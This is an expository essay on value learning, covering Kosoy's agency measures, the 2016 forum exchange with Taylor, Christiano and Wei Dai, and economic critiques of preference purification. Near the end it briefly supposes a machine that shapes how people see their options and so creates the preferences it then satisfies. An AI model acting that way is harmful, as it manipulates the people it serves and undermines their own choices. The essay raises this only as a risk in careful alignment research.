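# Using a theory of bounded agents' values to infer human values

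## The question and where it comes from

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to have machines learn what people value, so that nobody has to write it all down beforehand. One proposal is to start from a theory of what bounded agents value. The theory would be a formula that would take a description of any reasoner with limited time, memory and computing power and return what that reasoner values. Someone could then apply it to a person, such as a nurse who is saving for a house and buys a lottery ticket every Friday without ever having worked out the odds. The question is whether the result would be what she values, in a form that a powerful machine could safely act on, or whether finding out what she wants would still take a great deal of work.

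This literature represents an agent's values as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, use the term "reward function" instead. An ideally rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is. People are bounded agents: they must choose with limited time, memory and computing power, so they can choose badly by their own standards because the calculation was too long to do. Suppose the nurse's ticket costs $2 and carries a 1 in 10 million chance of $1 million. It pays back ten cents on average, so buying it is a mistake if money is all she wants from it.

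But money may not be all she wants from the ticket. The standard technique for such cases is inverse reinforcement learning, which Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe as trying to infer people's rewards or preferences from their observed behaviour. The technique always needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. If we assume that the nurse knows the odds and acts on them correctly, her purchase implies that she gets at least $1.90 worth of excitement out of a Friday evening. If we assume instead that she thinks her chance is 1 in 100,000, money alone explains the purchase, since the ticket then looks worth ten dollars to her. Her purchase fits both assumptions, but a machine working on her behalf would keep buying tickets under the first and show her the arithmetic under the second.

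Much work on inverse reinforcement learning aims only to copy human performance, and at best to match it. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) uses "ambitious" for the attempt to learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine maximising it could do better for people than they do for themselves. This aim makes it much more important to tell values from mistakes. A machine that copies a nurse repeats her mistake and does the same harm she already does, but one that maximises a utility function that counts the mistake as a value will pursue it much more competently than she ever could.

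### The exchange of 2016

The sharpest early discussion of the direct route from a theory of bounded agents to human values took place in the comments on a forum post, "Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems". Jessica Taylor wrote the post while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI (2016) listed it on 5 March 2016 among the new items on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical work on such questions. An act-based system chooses each action by what its user would approve of or want in the short term. A goal-directed system pursues a long-term goal that someone has to supply.

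Vanessa Kosoy, introduced as a research associate at MIRI in Filan's (2022) podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, proposed a way to supply it. She would first define exactly what it means for an agent that is part of the physical world to have a given system of values. She would then use that definition to specify a procedure for inferring an agent's unknown values from outside observations of the agent, its source code, or some of each. Kosoy did not want the plan to depend on first copying a whole human brain into software, which she thought far too risky to rely on.

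Taylor doubted that this would work. A procedure of this kind has to model human imperfections as well as rational behaviour, and she expected modelling the imperfections to take a huge amount of work, closer to psychology than to decision theory. She also pointed to the lack of feedback. A program's prediction of what a person will do in the next minute can be checked a minute later, but no observation can show whether the utility function it infers for that person is right, so the designers would more or less have to get cognitive science right at the first attempt. She had more hope for a cautious variant that doesn't commit to a single model of human irrationality but looks for a result that is acceptable across a class of such models.

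Kosoy argued that the designers don't have to do the psychology themselves. If they can state what would count as success in such research, they can write that criterion into the machine's goal and leave the research to the machine. To show that the task is possible, she imagined an alien species, the Zerg, who have values and cognitive biases unlike ours and cooperate fully with anyone studying them. She argued that thousands of brilliant people working for generations would surely come to understand what the Zerg value. If they couldn't, the Zerg's values would be unknowable to outsiders in principle, and by the same reasoning no human could know another's values even approximately.

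The argument is persuasive that the approach is possible, but less so that it is direct, since generations of study by thousands of people would count as "more work". The story also assumes that the investigators could tell when they had understood the Zerg correctly, which Taylor's point about feedback puts in doubt. Kosoy granted that testing was very hard. She suggested using a mathematically superhuman machine to compare simple, formally described scenarios under the inferred utility function, but conceded that this would leave plenty of room for errors in complicated ones.

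Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who works on AI alignment, raised a different objection. He did not think that any utility function, meaning a map from states of affairs to degrees of liking, represents human behaviour, including his own, well. He accepted that people would be happy to have some utility functions maximised, and that watching people is the way to construct one. But he doubted any proposal to construct it *directly*, by solving an inverse problem on human behaviour, although he allowed that solving such problems might be a useful ingredient. He was particularly sceptical of Kosoy's proposal to look for the utility function that a given person pursues most intelligently according to a formal measure, and he asked what utility function this would give for a committee whose members want different things. His alternative was indirect normativity, which defines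 the goal as whatever people would conclude after very long and well-supported deliberation. Kosoy replied that inverse optimisation, done properly, would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone having to describe the setting in which it takes place, and she illustrated this with a patient choosing between two pills. Much of the rest of their exchange concerned whether anyone could train a machine to carry out the inference.

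The cryptographer Wei Dai then posed a harder version of the alien case, in which many Zerg believe that their values depend on the answers to philosophical problems they have not solved. Dai listed five things an investigator might do: wait for the Zerg to solve the problems; find an algorithm for philosophy, or a formal definition of a correct solution, and apply computing power to it; solve the problems personally, given enough talent; learn philosophy from the Zerg and then help them; or upload some Zerg into a computer and simulate them until they finish. Kosoy answered that her method resembled the last, and was similar to Christiano's in that respect. She reasoned that the Zerg already use some implicit rules when they think about such problems, so a good enough model of them would contain the answer they would eventually reach. The formula must therefore do more than fit a utility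 function to the nurse's purchases, because it must also capture what she would conclude about lotteries, and perhaps about much else, if she had time to think it through.

By the end, the parties were closer to agreement than at the start. Kosoy said her real disagreement with Taylor was about the importance of a theory of agents that are part of the physical world. Without such a theory, she argued, it is meaningless to speak of utility functions over physical reality. Taylor answered that there was probably no fundamental disagreement. She wrote that a theory of values for computationally bounded agents would be useful and was almost certainly an important component of a full solution to value learning. But she expected that nobody could turn such a definition directly into a way of inferring human values robustly: "that will require a lot more work." This was a forecast, and she offered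 no proof that using the definition directly must fail.

### Four things a theory of values may supply

Kosoy and Taylor could both value the same theory and expect such different things from it because the phrase "a theory of values" covers several useful results, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

At a minimum, a theory of bounded agents' values can define what it is for an agent to value something, exactly enough that every case has an answer, even if no one can find it. Shah isolates this task as the specification problem and allows hopelessly impractical solutions that use unlimited computing power and data. The data may even include what a person would do in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there. If a definition fails under those conditions, better engineering won't fix it.

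Defining what it means to hold a value doesn't establish whether any evidence can show which values an agent holds. It may be clear what it would mean for the nurse to value the excitement and not the money, even though every ticket she has ever bought is consistent with her valuing either one. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that observing an agent's behaviour cannot determine its values when nobody knows how rational it is. Looking inside the brain adds facts, but somebody must still decide how to interpret them as values, as Shah accepts in the discussion under his essay.

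Inferring values in practice also requires a procedure that a real computer can run on the evidence in a reasonable time. Assuming unlimited resources hides some ordinary ways this procedure can fail, and Shah names a few. The machine may act on its estimate before the estimate has settled. The search may get stuck on a utility function that is better than similar ones but still poor. Or the machine may apply what it has learned in circumstances so different from the original ones that the learned function no longer holds.

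Lastly, a theory may supply the tolerance of error that Taylor calls for with the word "robustly". Every workable account of human mistakes will be somewhat wrong. Shah discusses a proposal that in effect treats everything people do as possibly mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this is better than most such accounts but describes a way it could fail. People say they want freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting the machine argue with them about what they care about. A utility function inferred on that basis would be wrong, but it might still be close enough to the truth for a very good future. In 2016, Kosoy also asked only for a reasonable approximation, one precise enough to tell a good future from a terrible one. The direct route therefore depends on tolerance of error from the outset, and the definition alone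 doesn't show how much error is tolerable.

### Prediction as a model for values

Kosoy was confident that a vague idea such as "human values" would one day have a rigorous definition, largely because of an analogy with scientific inference. People inferred physical laws from observations for centuries without an exact account of what they were doing. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff gave such an account, now called Solomonoff induction, at least for an idealised predictor.

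It works on strings of bits, which can encode any record of observations. Fix a universal computer, that is, one able to run any program, and consider every program whose output begins with the string *x* seen so far. Give each of them the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that a program of 10 bits weighs about a million times as much as one of 30 bits. The total weight of *x* is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

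where a program counts once, and not again for every way of padding it with idle instructions. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). After 01010101 the very short program "repeat 01" carries much of the weight, and the prediction leans heavily towards 0. Longer programs that print the same eight bits and then do something else stay in the sum with small weights, and each new observation removes those that it contradicts.

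No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The sum runs over infinitely many programs, and evaluating it exactly requires knowing which of them will print another bit and which will run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle questions of this kind. Solomonoff induction defines ideal prediction, which practical methods can approximate and theorists can use as a standard for judging them. The definition is still partly arbitrary because the program lengths depend on the choice of computer. Kosoy raised this point herself, but argued that all uncontrived computers lead to similar weights. She expected uncontrived definitions of value extraction to agree too, closely enough that a machine maximising any of the results would produce a good future.

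Christiano found the comparison strange because he had taken powerful inference for granted and was asking what problem to apply it to. Kosoy explained that one vague practice had turned out to have an exact core and another might too; she was not proposing to run Solomonoff induction on people. In that sense the analogy is fair, and it supports the hope for a definition.

It gives much less support to the rest of the route. Prediction doesn't depend on which program is "really" producing the data if the candidates agree on every future bit. But two utility functions that agree on everything the nurse has done so far can lead a powerful machine to act in opposite ways. Each new bit also reveals whether a prediction was wrong, and Taylor found that this kind of feedback is missing for values.

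### The premises of the direct route

Anyone who infers the nurse's values directly from a theory of bounded agents, and then lets a machine act on the result, has to assume all of the following.

1. *People have such values.* There is something in or about a person that a utility function can state. Christiano doubted this even of himself. Kosoy answered that without it no choice could be right or wrong.
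2. *There is a way to tell mistakes from values.* The theory must sort the nurse's ticket into one class or the other, although both show up as the same purchase.
3. *The evidence fixes one answer.* Enough facts about her behaviour, or her brain, leave a single utility function standing, or a family whose members agree wherever it matters.
4. *The answer survives modelling errors.* When the account of how she reasons is somewhat wrong, the inferred values are only somewhat wrong too, and a machine that maximises them still does her good.
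5. *A machine can compute it.* Some procedure reaches the answer, or comes near enough, with time and data that its builders could really have.
6. *The answer refers to the real world.* The nurse wants a house, and not merely the experience of seeing one. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy observed that the classical picture of an agent has an input channel, an output channel and no physical world, and that human values may not be expressible in terms of a person's inputs and outputs at all.

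## Defining an agent's values by how well it pursues them

All six premises require a definition to apply. To develop one, Kosoy started from a formula for measuring intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They wanted to score every possible agent on a single scale, so they imagined each agent at work in every environment that a computer could simulate.

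### The Legg-Hutter measure

The lecture notes *AIXI and universal intelligence* give the formula as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over the environments μ.

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule for what it does in every situation. Each environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. K(μ) is the environment's description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. The sum excludes environments where the total reward could grow without limit.

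The weights follow the same rule as in Solomonoff induction, so an agent scores well mainly by doing well in simple environments. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, make this connection plainer by merging all the weighted environments into one mixture and taking the policy's expected reward in that mixture. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gets the top score, though no computer can run it. It predicts the results of its actions as in Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

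In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview of her research programme, Kosoy names two limitations of the Legg-Hutter measure. One is that the score depends on the choice of universal computer, the machine whose programs supply the description lengths. Switching machines changes any description length by at most a constant, which has only a mild effect on most quantities of this kind. But the Legg-Hutter measure puts description lengths in an exponent, where a constant of 7 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 128. Suppose one environment rewards pressing a left-hand button and another rewards pressing a right-hand one. If a machine describes the first in 3 bits and the second in 10, an agent that presses the left button scores far higher than one that presses the right. A machine with the lengths swapped reverses the ranking.

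Even AIXI can look foolish if its universal Turing machine is an unlucky choice. It may start out convinced that every action but one leads to a hell it can't escape, and so repeat that one action forever. Experience won't correct this belief because, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out, AIXI is only sure to learn the value of the actions it takes.

The other limitation, which matters more for values, is that Legg and Hutter treat reward as one of the things the agent observes, so every agent has the same goal of getting as much reward as possible. The nurse who buys a weekly lottery ticket receives no such signal. We could use the measure to estimate how well she would collect points if someone started awarding them, but not to find out what she is after now.

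### Turning the measure round

In 2016 Kosoy proposed adapting Legg and Hutter's measure, which compares agents on a fixed goal, to compare goals for a fixed agent. Any utility function U can replace the fixed reward, and I(A, U) is the intelligence with which agent A pursues U. A's values would be the U for which I(A, U) is high. She hadn't settled whether to treat some utility functions as more likely than others from the start, or whether the formula needed further variables, such as the agent's own beliefs about the world. It needs both, because without them it gives absurd answers.

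If I(A, U) is just the amount of U that A can expect to achieve, then every agent succeeds completely at a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum value. Comparing A with other policies rules out that function, since they all succeed completely too. But the comparison still allows a worse one, which is 1 for doing exactly what A does and 0 for anything else. Whether A is the nurse, a sleepwalker or a rock, no policy can achieve more of this U than A does.

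A theorist can use the same trick with beliefs. If the theorist assumes the nurse believes that even the slightest departure from her actual behaviour would be catastrophic, her behaviour becomes the best choice for almost any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use cases like these to argue against inferring values from behaviour, but Kosoy thinks she can answer their argument. She penalises every interpretation according to the length of its description, reasoning that contrived interpretations need long descriptions.

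### Counting the policies that do as well

In a version that Kosoy presented in a 2022 talk, the agent competes against policies drawn at random:

g(A | U) = −log₂ Pr[a randomly drawn policy achieves at least as much U as A does].

If half of all random policies do as well as A, the score is 1 bit, and each further halving of that fraction adds another bit. If 1 in 64 does as well, the score is 6 bits, because 1/64 is six halvings. Kosoy then subtracts K(U), the description length of the utility function, to measure how well U explains A's behaviour.

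On each of six Fridays, the nurse can buy or not buy, which gives 64 possible plans, and she buys every time. We assume for now that each plan is equally likely to be drawn. The table compares four interpretations of what she is doing, using description lengths invented for this example.

| Interpretation | Plans that do at least as well | Score in bits | Description length | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
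| She wants the excitement of a ticket | 1 of 64 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| She wants money and knows the odds | 64 of 64 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| She wants money and thinks her chance is 1 in 100,000 | 1 of 64 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| She is equally happy whatever happens | 64 of 64 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If she wants money and knows the odds, buying every week is the worst plan, so all 64 plans do at least as well, but if she overrates her chances, it looks like the best plan to her. The third interpretation therefore explains her purchases as well as the first, but its description is longer because it must specify a false belief as well as a goal. Kosoy's 2022 version also makes each U's probability proportional to 2 raised to its net score. Applying the same rule to whole interpretations makes the excitement interpretation eight times as likely as the one in which she wants money and is mistaken about the odds.

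Suppose a colleague tosses a coin each Friday to decide whether to buy, and ends up buying in the first, fourth and fifth of six weeks. A utility function that rewards exactly this pattern also scores 6 bits, because only one plan in 64 matches it. But writing down an arbitrary pattern of six choices takes 6 bits, plus a few more to turn the list into a utility function, so this contrived interpretation has no net gain.

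The repair works in this case because the colleague's pattern has no shorter description. It fails for longer records if every sequence of actions is still treated as equally likely. Suppose a 30-bit program generates somebody's choices over 100 Fridays. Only one sequence in 2^100 matches them all, so the utility function "do what this program does" scores 100 bits, minus about 30 for its description, for a net score of about 70. Its lead grows with every additional week. Given a long enough record, the procedure would yield the result that a person values behaving exactly as they do.

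Kosoy avoids this by drawing programs instead of sequences, with shorter programs more likely. If the agent's policy is a 30-bit program, it is drawn with probability at least 2^(−30). That policy is always among those that do as well as the agent, so no utility function can give the agent more than 30 bits, and the contrived one's net score is again roughly zero. An ordinary utility function can still have a net score above zero if it is much shorter than the program.

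This also changes the nurse's result. "Buy every Friday" is a very short program that a random draw will often produce, so her ticket habit alone scores hardly any bits under any interpretation. Any evidence of her values must come from the rest of her life, where she does many things that are hard to do by accident, such as saving for a house.

### The formula of 2023

The definition in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* keeps this idea but puts the length of a program where the earlier version had a probability. Kosoy calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, and proposes it tentatively. In slightly simplified notation it is

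g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected U as π does, given the beliefs M. The beliefs take the form of a universal computer, whose short programs are the hypotheses that the agent finds likely at the outset. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs together.

The formula scores each interpretation of the agent, which consists of a goal and a set of beliefs. An interpretation's score is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent, judged by that goal and those beliefs, minus the length of the interpretation itself. If the program takes 1,000 bits and the goal and beliefs take 300, the interpretation scores 700. The agent's score is the highest score of any interpretation, and the natural candidates for its utility function are the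 goals in interpretations that reach or come close to that score.

The formula also deals with both complaints about Legg and Hutter's measure. The goal and the universal computer that encodes the agent's beliefs are now both unknowns to be found. A second universal computer still has to supply the description lengths, but these no longer appear in an exponent, and Kosoy reports that changing this computer changes the score by at most a constant.

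The shortest program for a policy that does as well as π can't be longer than π's own description, since π itself is such a policy, so the score can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant. Kosoy suggests thinking of the score as the number of bits in an agent's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI's score is infinite because no computable policy does as well as AIXI by AIXI's own goal and beliefs. Computable policies have finite scores, but there is no upper bound on how high those scores can be.

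A long description does not guarantee a high score. A list of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits to write down, but there should be no short goal that the tosses serve unusually well. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that a policy generated at random will almost never be very agentic. She also lists two variants that use random draws over policies, as the 2022 version did, and leaves open how closely they agree with the main one. She slightly prefers the main version for convenience, since she knows it has one of the properties she wants and doesn't know whether the variants do.

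### Charging for computation

The formula has a serious gap as a definition of what *bounded* agents value, because description length does not measure how long a program runs. A reader's comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the consequence with a program that pursues a goal by brute force, searching through an enormous number of possible plans. The program's text consists of a general search routine, a description of the goal and a number that sets how long to search.

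Suppose the program's goal takes 2,000 bits to specify, the length of its search takes 20, and the rest of the program takes 500. The whole program is then 2,520 bits long, and subtracting the goal's 2,000 bits leaves a score of at most 520 under that interpretation. A much longer search would make the program a much better agent but hardly raise this maximum, since a short formula can specify a huge number. The reader gave a heuristic argument, not a proof, that other interpretations wouldn't fix the low score. A program could therefore pursue its goal extremely well and still barely count as an agent.

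Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and therefore regarded the version without limits on computation as a toy model. A realistic version would replace description length with a measure that includes computing resources. She had already sketched such a measure, which adds up the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to run, and the time and memory needed to prepare it beforehand (for a machine-learning system, its training). It uses the logarithms of the times, so searching all of the roughly one million possible 20-bit answers adds about as much to the total as storing the answer.

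When resources are counted this way, an agent scores high if its goal takes few resources to state but many to achieve. In chess, for example, a few lines of code can check whether a game is won, but playing as well as a grandmaster takes a great deal of calculation or stored knowledge. The same is true of much of what people do, so the version that counts resources is a far better candidate for a theory of human values than the 2023 formula.

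It is also much less finished. Kosoy wants the realistic version to use what she calls a frugal universal prior, a way of weighting hypotheses that favours simple ones and is rich enough to describe the real world, but still allows a feasible algorithm to find good policies. Finding such a prior is an open problem in her programme. Kosoy's more recent papers are about learning theory, including a form of prediction in which the learner may give several answers at once. They may help with the foundations, but no revised version of the measure seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

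### A rival measure based on prediction

Matt MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt (2024) defined goal-directedness without referring to program length. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning. By this measure, an agent pursues U to the extent that assuming it pursues U helps us predict what it does. For each average amount of U, they consider the most random policy that achieves it. They take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's behaviour, and the score is how much better it predicts than guessing with equal odds on every option.

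If the nurse buys a ticket every Friday, we can predict each purchase with certainty from the hypothesis that she wants excitement, while a blind guess gives each purchase a probability of one half. The advantage is 1 bit a week, or 6 bits over six weeks, which matches the raw score in the simple count of 64 plans. If she buys at random, on average three Fridays out of four, the best prediction gives a purchase a probability of three quarters each week, and the advantage falls to about 0.19 bits a week.

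This measure has a large practical advantage in that it can be computed, whereas no algorithm can compute description lengths in general. MacDermott and his co-authors give algorithms for the measure and tried them in small experiments. They can apply it to a known utility function, a class of candidate functions, or a set of variables the agent might care about. But the measure doesn't penalize contrived candidates. If the class includes a function that rewards exactly what the agent does, that function will predict the agent perfectly, so whoever chooses the class has to exclude it. The model of error is also narrow. It allows for a nurse who sometimes acts at random, but not for one who misjudges the odds in the same direction every week, unless someone builds the misjudgement into the description of her situation.

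Biologists have also used a random baseline. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines intelligence as the efficiency of a search, measured by the base-10 logarithm of the work a random walk would take divided by the work the organism does. An amoeba that follows a chemical trail with a hundredth of the work of a random walk scores 2. This measure closely resembles Kosoy's count, but it takes the problem the amoeba has to solve as an input, whereas Kosoy has to infer the problem.

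### What the theorist has to choose

To apply Kosoy's measure, though, we need to know the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. A record of the nurse's life contains only a small part of her policy. We also need a boundary between the agent and the world, since a policy maps inputs to outputs. Kosoy asks whether a person's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, or of the cortex alone. Each choice gives a different policy. She hopes that a theory of agents as parts of the physical world will eventually settle where the boundary lies.

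The agent's beliefs can be either an input to the formula or an output. In the full formula, the same maximisation yields both the beliefs and the goal. To study how one might infer a utility function, Kosoy begins with the easier case in which the beliefs are already known. For the nurse, this would mean being told what she thinks her chances are, which would show whether she is acting from a love of excitement or a mistake about money.

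The theorist also chooses how likely each policy is in the random draw or, in the 2023 version, the language for measuring the length of policies, goals and beliefs. In the version that penalizes computation, the theorist must also choose how heavily to penalize each computing resource. Kosoy guarantees that a change of language shifts the score by at most a constant. If an agent scores a million bits, a shift of a few hundred will hardly matter to the *total*.

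It is less reassuring when two interpretations account for the behaviour equally well, because a few bits can decide between them. In the table, excitement ranks higher because it takes 2 bits to describe, while money with mistaken odds takes 5. The ranking would flip in a language where excitement took 5 bits and money with mistaken odds took 3, even though the nurse's purchases would be the same. Kosoy hopes that richer evidence would remove this dependence on the language for agents with very high scores.

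Kosoy doesn't expect a stable answer for agents with low scores. She says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. The formula will still assign it one, because some interpretation always scores best or close to it, and the same is true of Christiano's divided committee. A person presumably scores far above a rock and far below AIXI, but nobody can compute that score. Kosoy also has no theorem that fixes how high a score must be before the best-scoring utility function counts as the agent's values.

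## Whether people have a utility function to be found

Kosoy's formula gives even a rock a best-scoring utility function, so finding one for the nurse wouldn't show that she has values of that form. Christiano doubted that any such function fitted his own behaviour, but Kosoy thought he was applying the wrong test. In her view, a utility function doesn't have to describe what people do, as long as it is a good standard for telling their better decisions from their worse ones.

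1. When behaviour fits no utility function, we commonly call it a cognitive bias, and the name suggests that something has gone wrong.
2. People who notice a bias in themselves try to correct it. They usually think that they acted stupidly and should have done something else, not that they have no idea what they want.
3. The best model of good and bad decisions therefore compares them by the expected value of some utility function, and this function represents the person's values better than the behaviour does.
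4. Facts about the person, and most likely facts about behaviour alone, fix which function it is. Otherwise values would have to exist on some plane outside the physical universe.

Kosoy claimed only that the consequences of biased behaviour are bad, other things being equal. She didn't claim that people want to become perfectly rational, since they may value some quirks of their minds for their own sake.

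People clearly make mistakes by their own standards. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can call this a mistake without any theory of the mind, because the customers want to pay less and we can rank the tariffs by price.

The step from there to a utility function is much weaker. A standard can be enough to identify some mistakes without ranking every pair of options, but a utility function ranks every pair because it gives each option a number. The ranking must also contain no circles, stay the same however someone presents the options, and treat gambles consistently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function can represent any preferences that meet conditions of this sort. Kosoy therefore needs people's preferences to meet them once the biases are gone. If "bias" just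 means a departure from these conditions, calling behaviour biased already assumes that the corrected version would meet them.

### What remains when the mistakes are gone

Economists have had the same argument. When experiments showed that people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter, many behavioural economists treated the inconsistencies as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, without explaining how the inner agent thinks or why its preferences should be consistent. Kosoy's proposal is open to the same objection, since she expects to split human behaviour into a rational component and an irrational one.

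In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. They gave another group the mug first and asked each student what price they would sell it back for, and the median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from the result which figure is the mistake.

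To test whether a good enough reasoner could work out their own preferences, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. He would even pay a little extra for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. They ask whether the display would still affect what SuperReasoner takes.

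Suppose SuperReasoner accepts that a food's place on the counter is no reason to value it more. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, because we know of no argument that there must be a formula for weighing health against enjoyment. Like Joe, he still feels inclined to take whatever is in front. If he does, his choice depends on the display, but he has made no mistake in reasoning, since he never judged the other food to be better.

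If that is right, we could remove every one of Joe's biases and still not find a complete ranking of cake and fruit. If we insisted that a rational person must have one, SuperReasoner could make one up, but a ranking he invents arbitrarily was not hidden in Joe all along. The usual argument that a rational person must have a complete ranking is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each of a series of swaps and ends up with what they had at the start but less money. Infante and colleagues answer that an agent who refuses every swap is safe from money pumps but has no preference ranking that could explain its choices.

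The thought experiment assumes that reasoning leaves the choice between cake and fruit undecided, so it doesn't prove that people's values have gaps. Anyone who believes that enough reflection settles every such question can reject that assumption. But Kosoy needs a reason to reject it, and the fact that people correct their biases isn't one.

### Correcting a mistake or making up one's mind

A famous case of self-correction seems at first to support Kosoy. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices between gambles. In 1954 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discussed a version in which each gamble's payoff depends on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

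| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer the certainty of gamble 1 to gamble 2, and many of the same people prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. Let *u* be the utility of $500,000 and *v* the utility of $2,500,000, and let the utility of receiving nothing be zero. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that u > 0.10v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10v. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means the opposite, that 0.10v > 0.11u.

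Savage gave the same two answers when he first met the problem. He then wrote out what each ticket paid under each gamble and saw that, in both choices, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he took. Both choices therefore depended on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

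Infante and colleagues point out that Savage settled the conflict by consulting another inclination that he happened to trust more. Someone else could keep the preference for gamble 4, give up the one for gamble 1 and be just as consistent. Savage himself said that such cases call for reflection and usually involve little deduction. A utility function can represent the preferences he ended up with, but his correction may have created them instead of uncovering them.

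The forum essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives an account of self-correction that is more favorable to Kosoy's view. It proposes that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs much as they revise others, using pleasant and unpleasant feelings as evidence. For example, a diner enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and concludes that it is good. The diner then learns that it consists of ant larvae, feels disgust, and thinks less of it. Later the diner attributes the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects, treats it as weak evidence about their values, and thinks somewhat better of the dish again.

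If this account is correct, there is something in the mind for a theory of values to find. But the evidence is mostly how people talk. For example, they say they thought they wanted something until they tried it. Such remarks count against Kosoy's claim that people who catch themselves in a mistake don't usually doubt what they want. Values that people can discover may also turn out to have gaps.

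*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later reply to the critique of purification, defends the practice without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons, so it avoids the doubtful psychology. But requiring Savage's attitudes to fit together doesn't by itself determine which of his two choices he should reverse.

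Infante and his co-authors accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may tidy the patient's inconsistent survey answers into a consistent ranking because she has to act on something, without claiming that the patient already had that ranking in mind. A machine could do the same, and Joe's indecision about cake wouldn't spoil the rough approximation that Kosoy asked for. It would matter more if people had no settled view on, say, how much freedom to give up for safety, because the designers' arbitrary way of filling the gap would have a large effect. A machine that controls how people see their options could also create the inclinations it then satisfies.

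### A ranking with gaps

It is also possible to leave the gaps alone. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice by the set X of available options and an "ancillary condition" d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would ignore, such as the layout of a counter. C(X, d) contains the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. Their ranking is

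x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) where x and y are both available, y is not in C(X, d).

In words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is there to be had.

Suppose Joe's cafeteria sells a large slice of cake, a small slice of the same cake, and fruit. Joe never takes the small slice when he could have the large one, wherever they are placed, so the large slice ranks above the small one. Between fruit and either slice, he takes whichever is in front, so the fruit has no rank relative to either slice.

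No utility function reproduces this pattern. If unranked options were equally good, the fruit would need the same number as both slices, but the large slice needs a higher number than the small one. A theorist who gives the fruit a number anyway adds a comparison that Joe's choices don't support.

The ranking still can't contain a cycle if the person would choose something from any finite set of options. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and that the person faces all three options. They would never choose b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available, so they would choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their ranking has the fewest gaps of any ranking that never places another available option above the one chosen.

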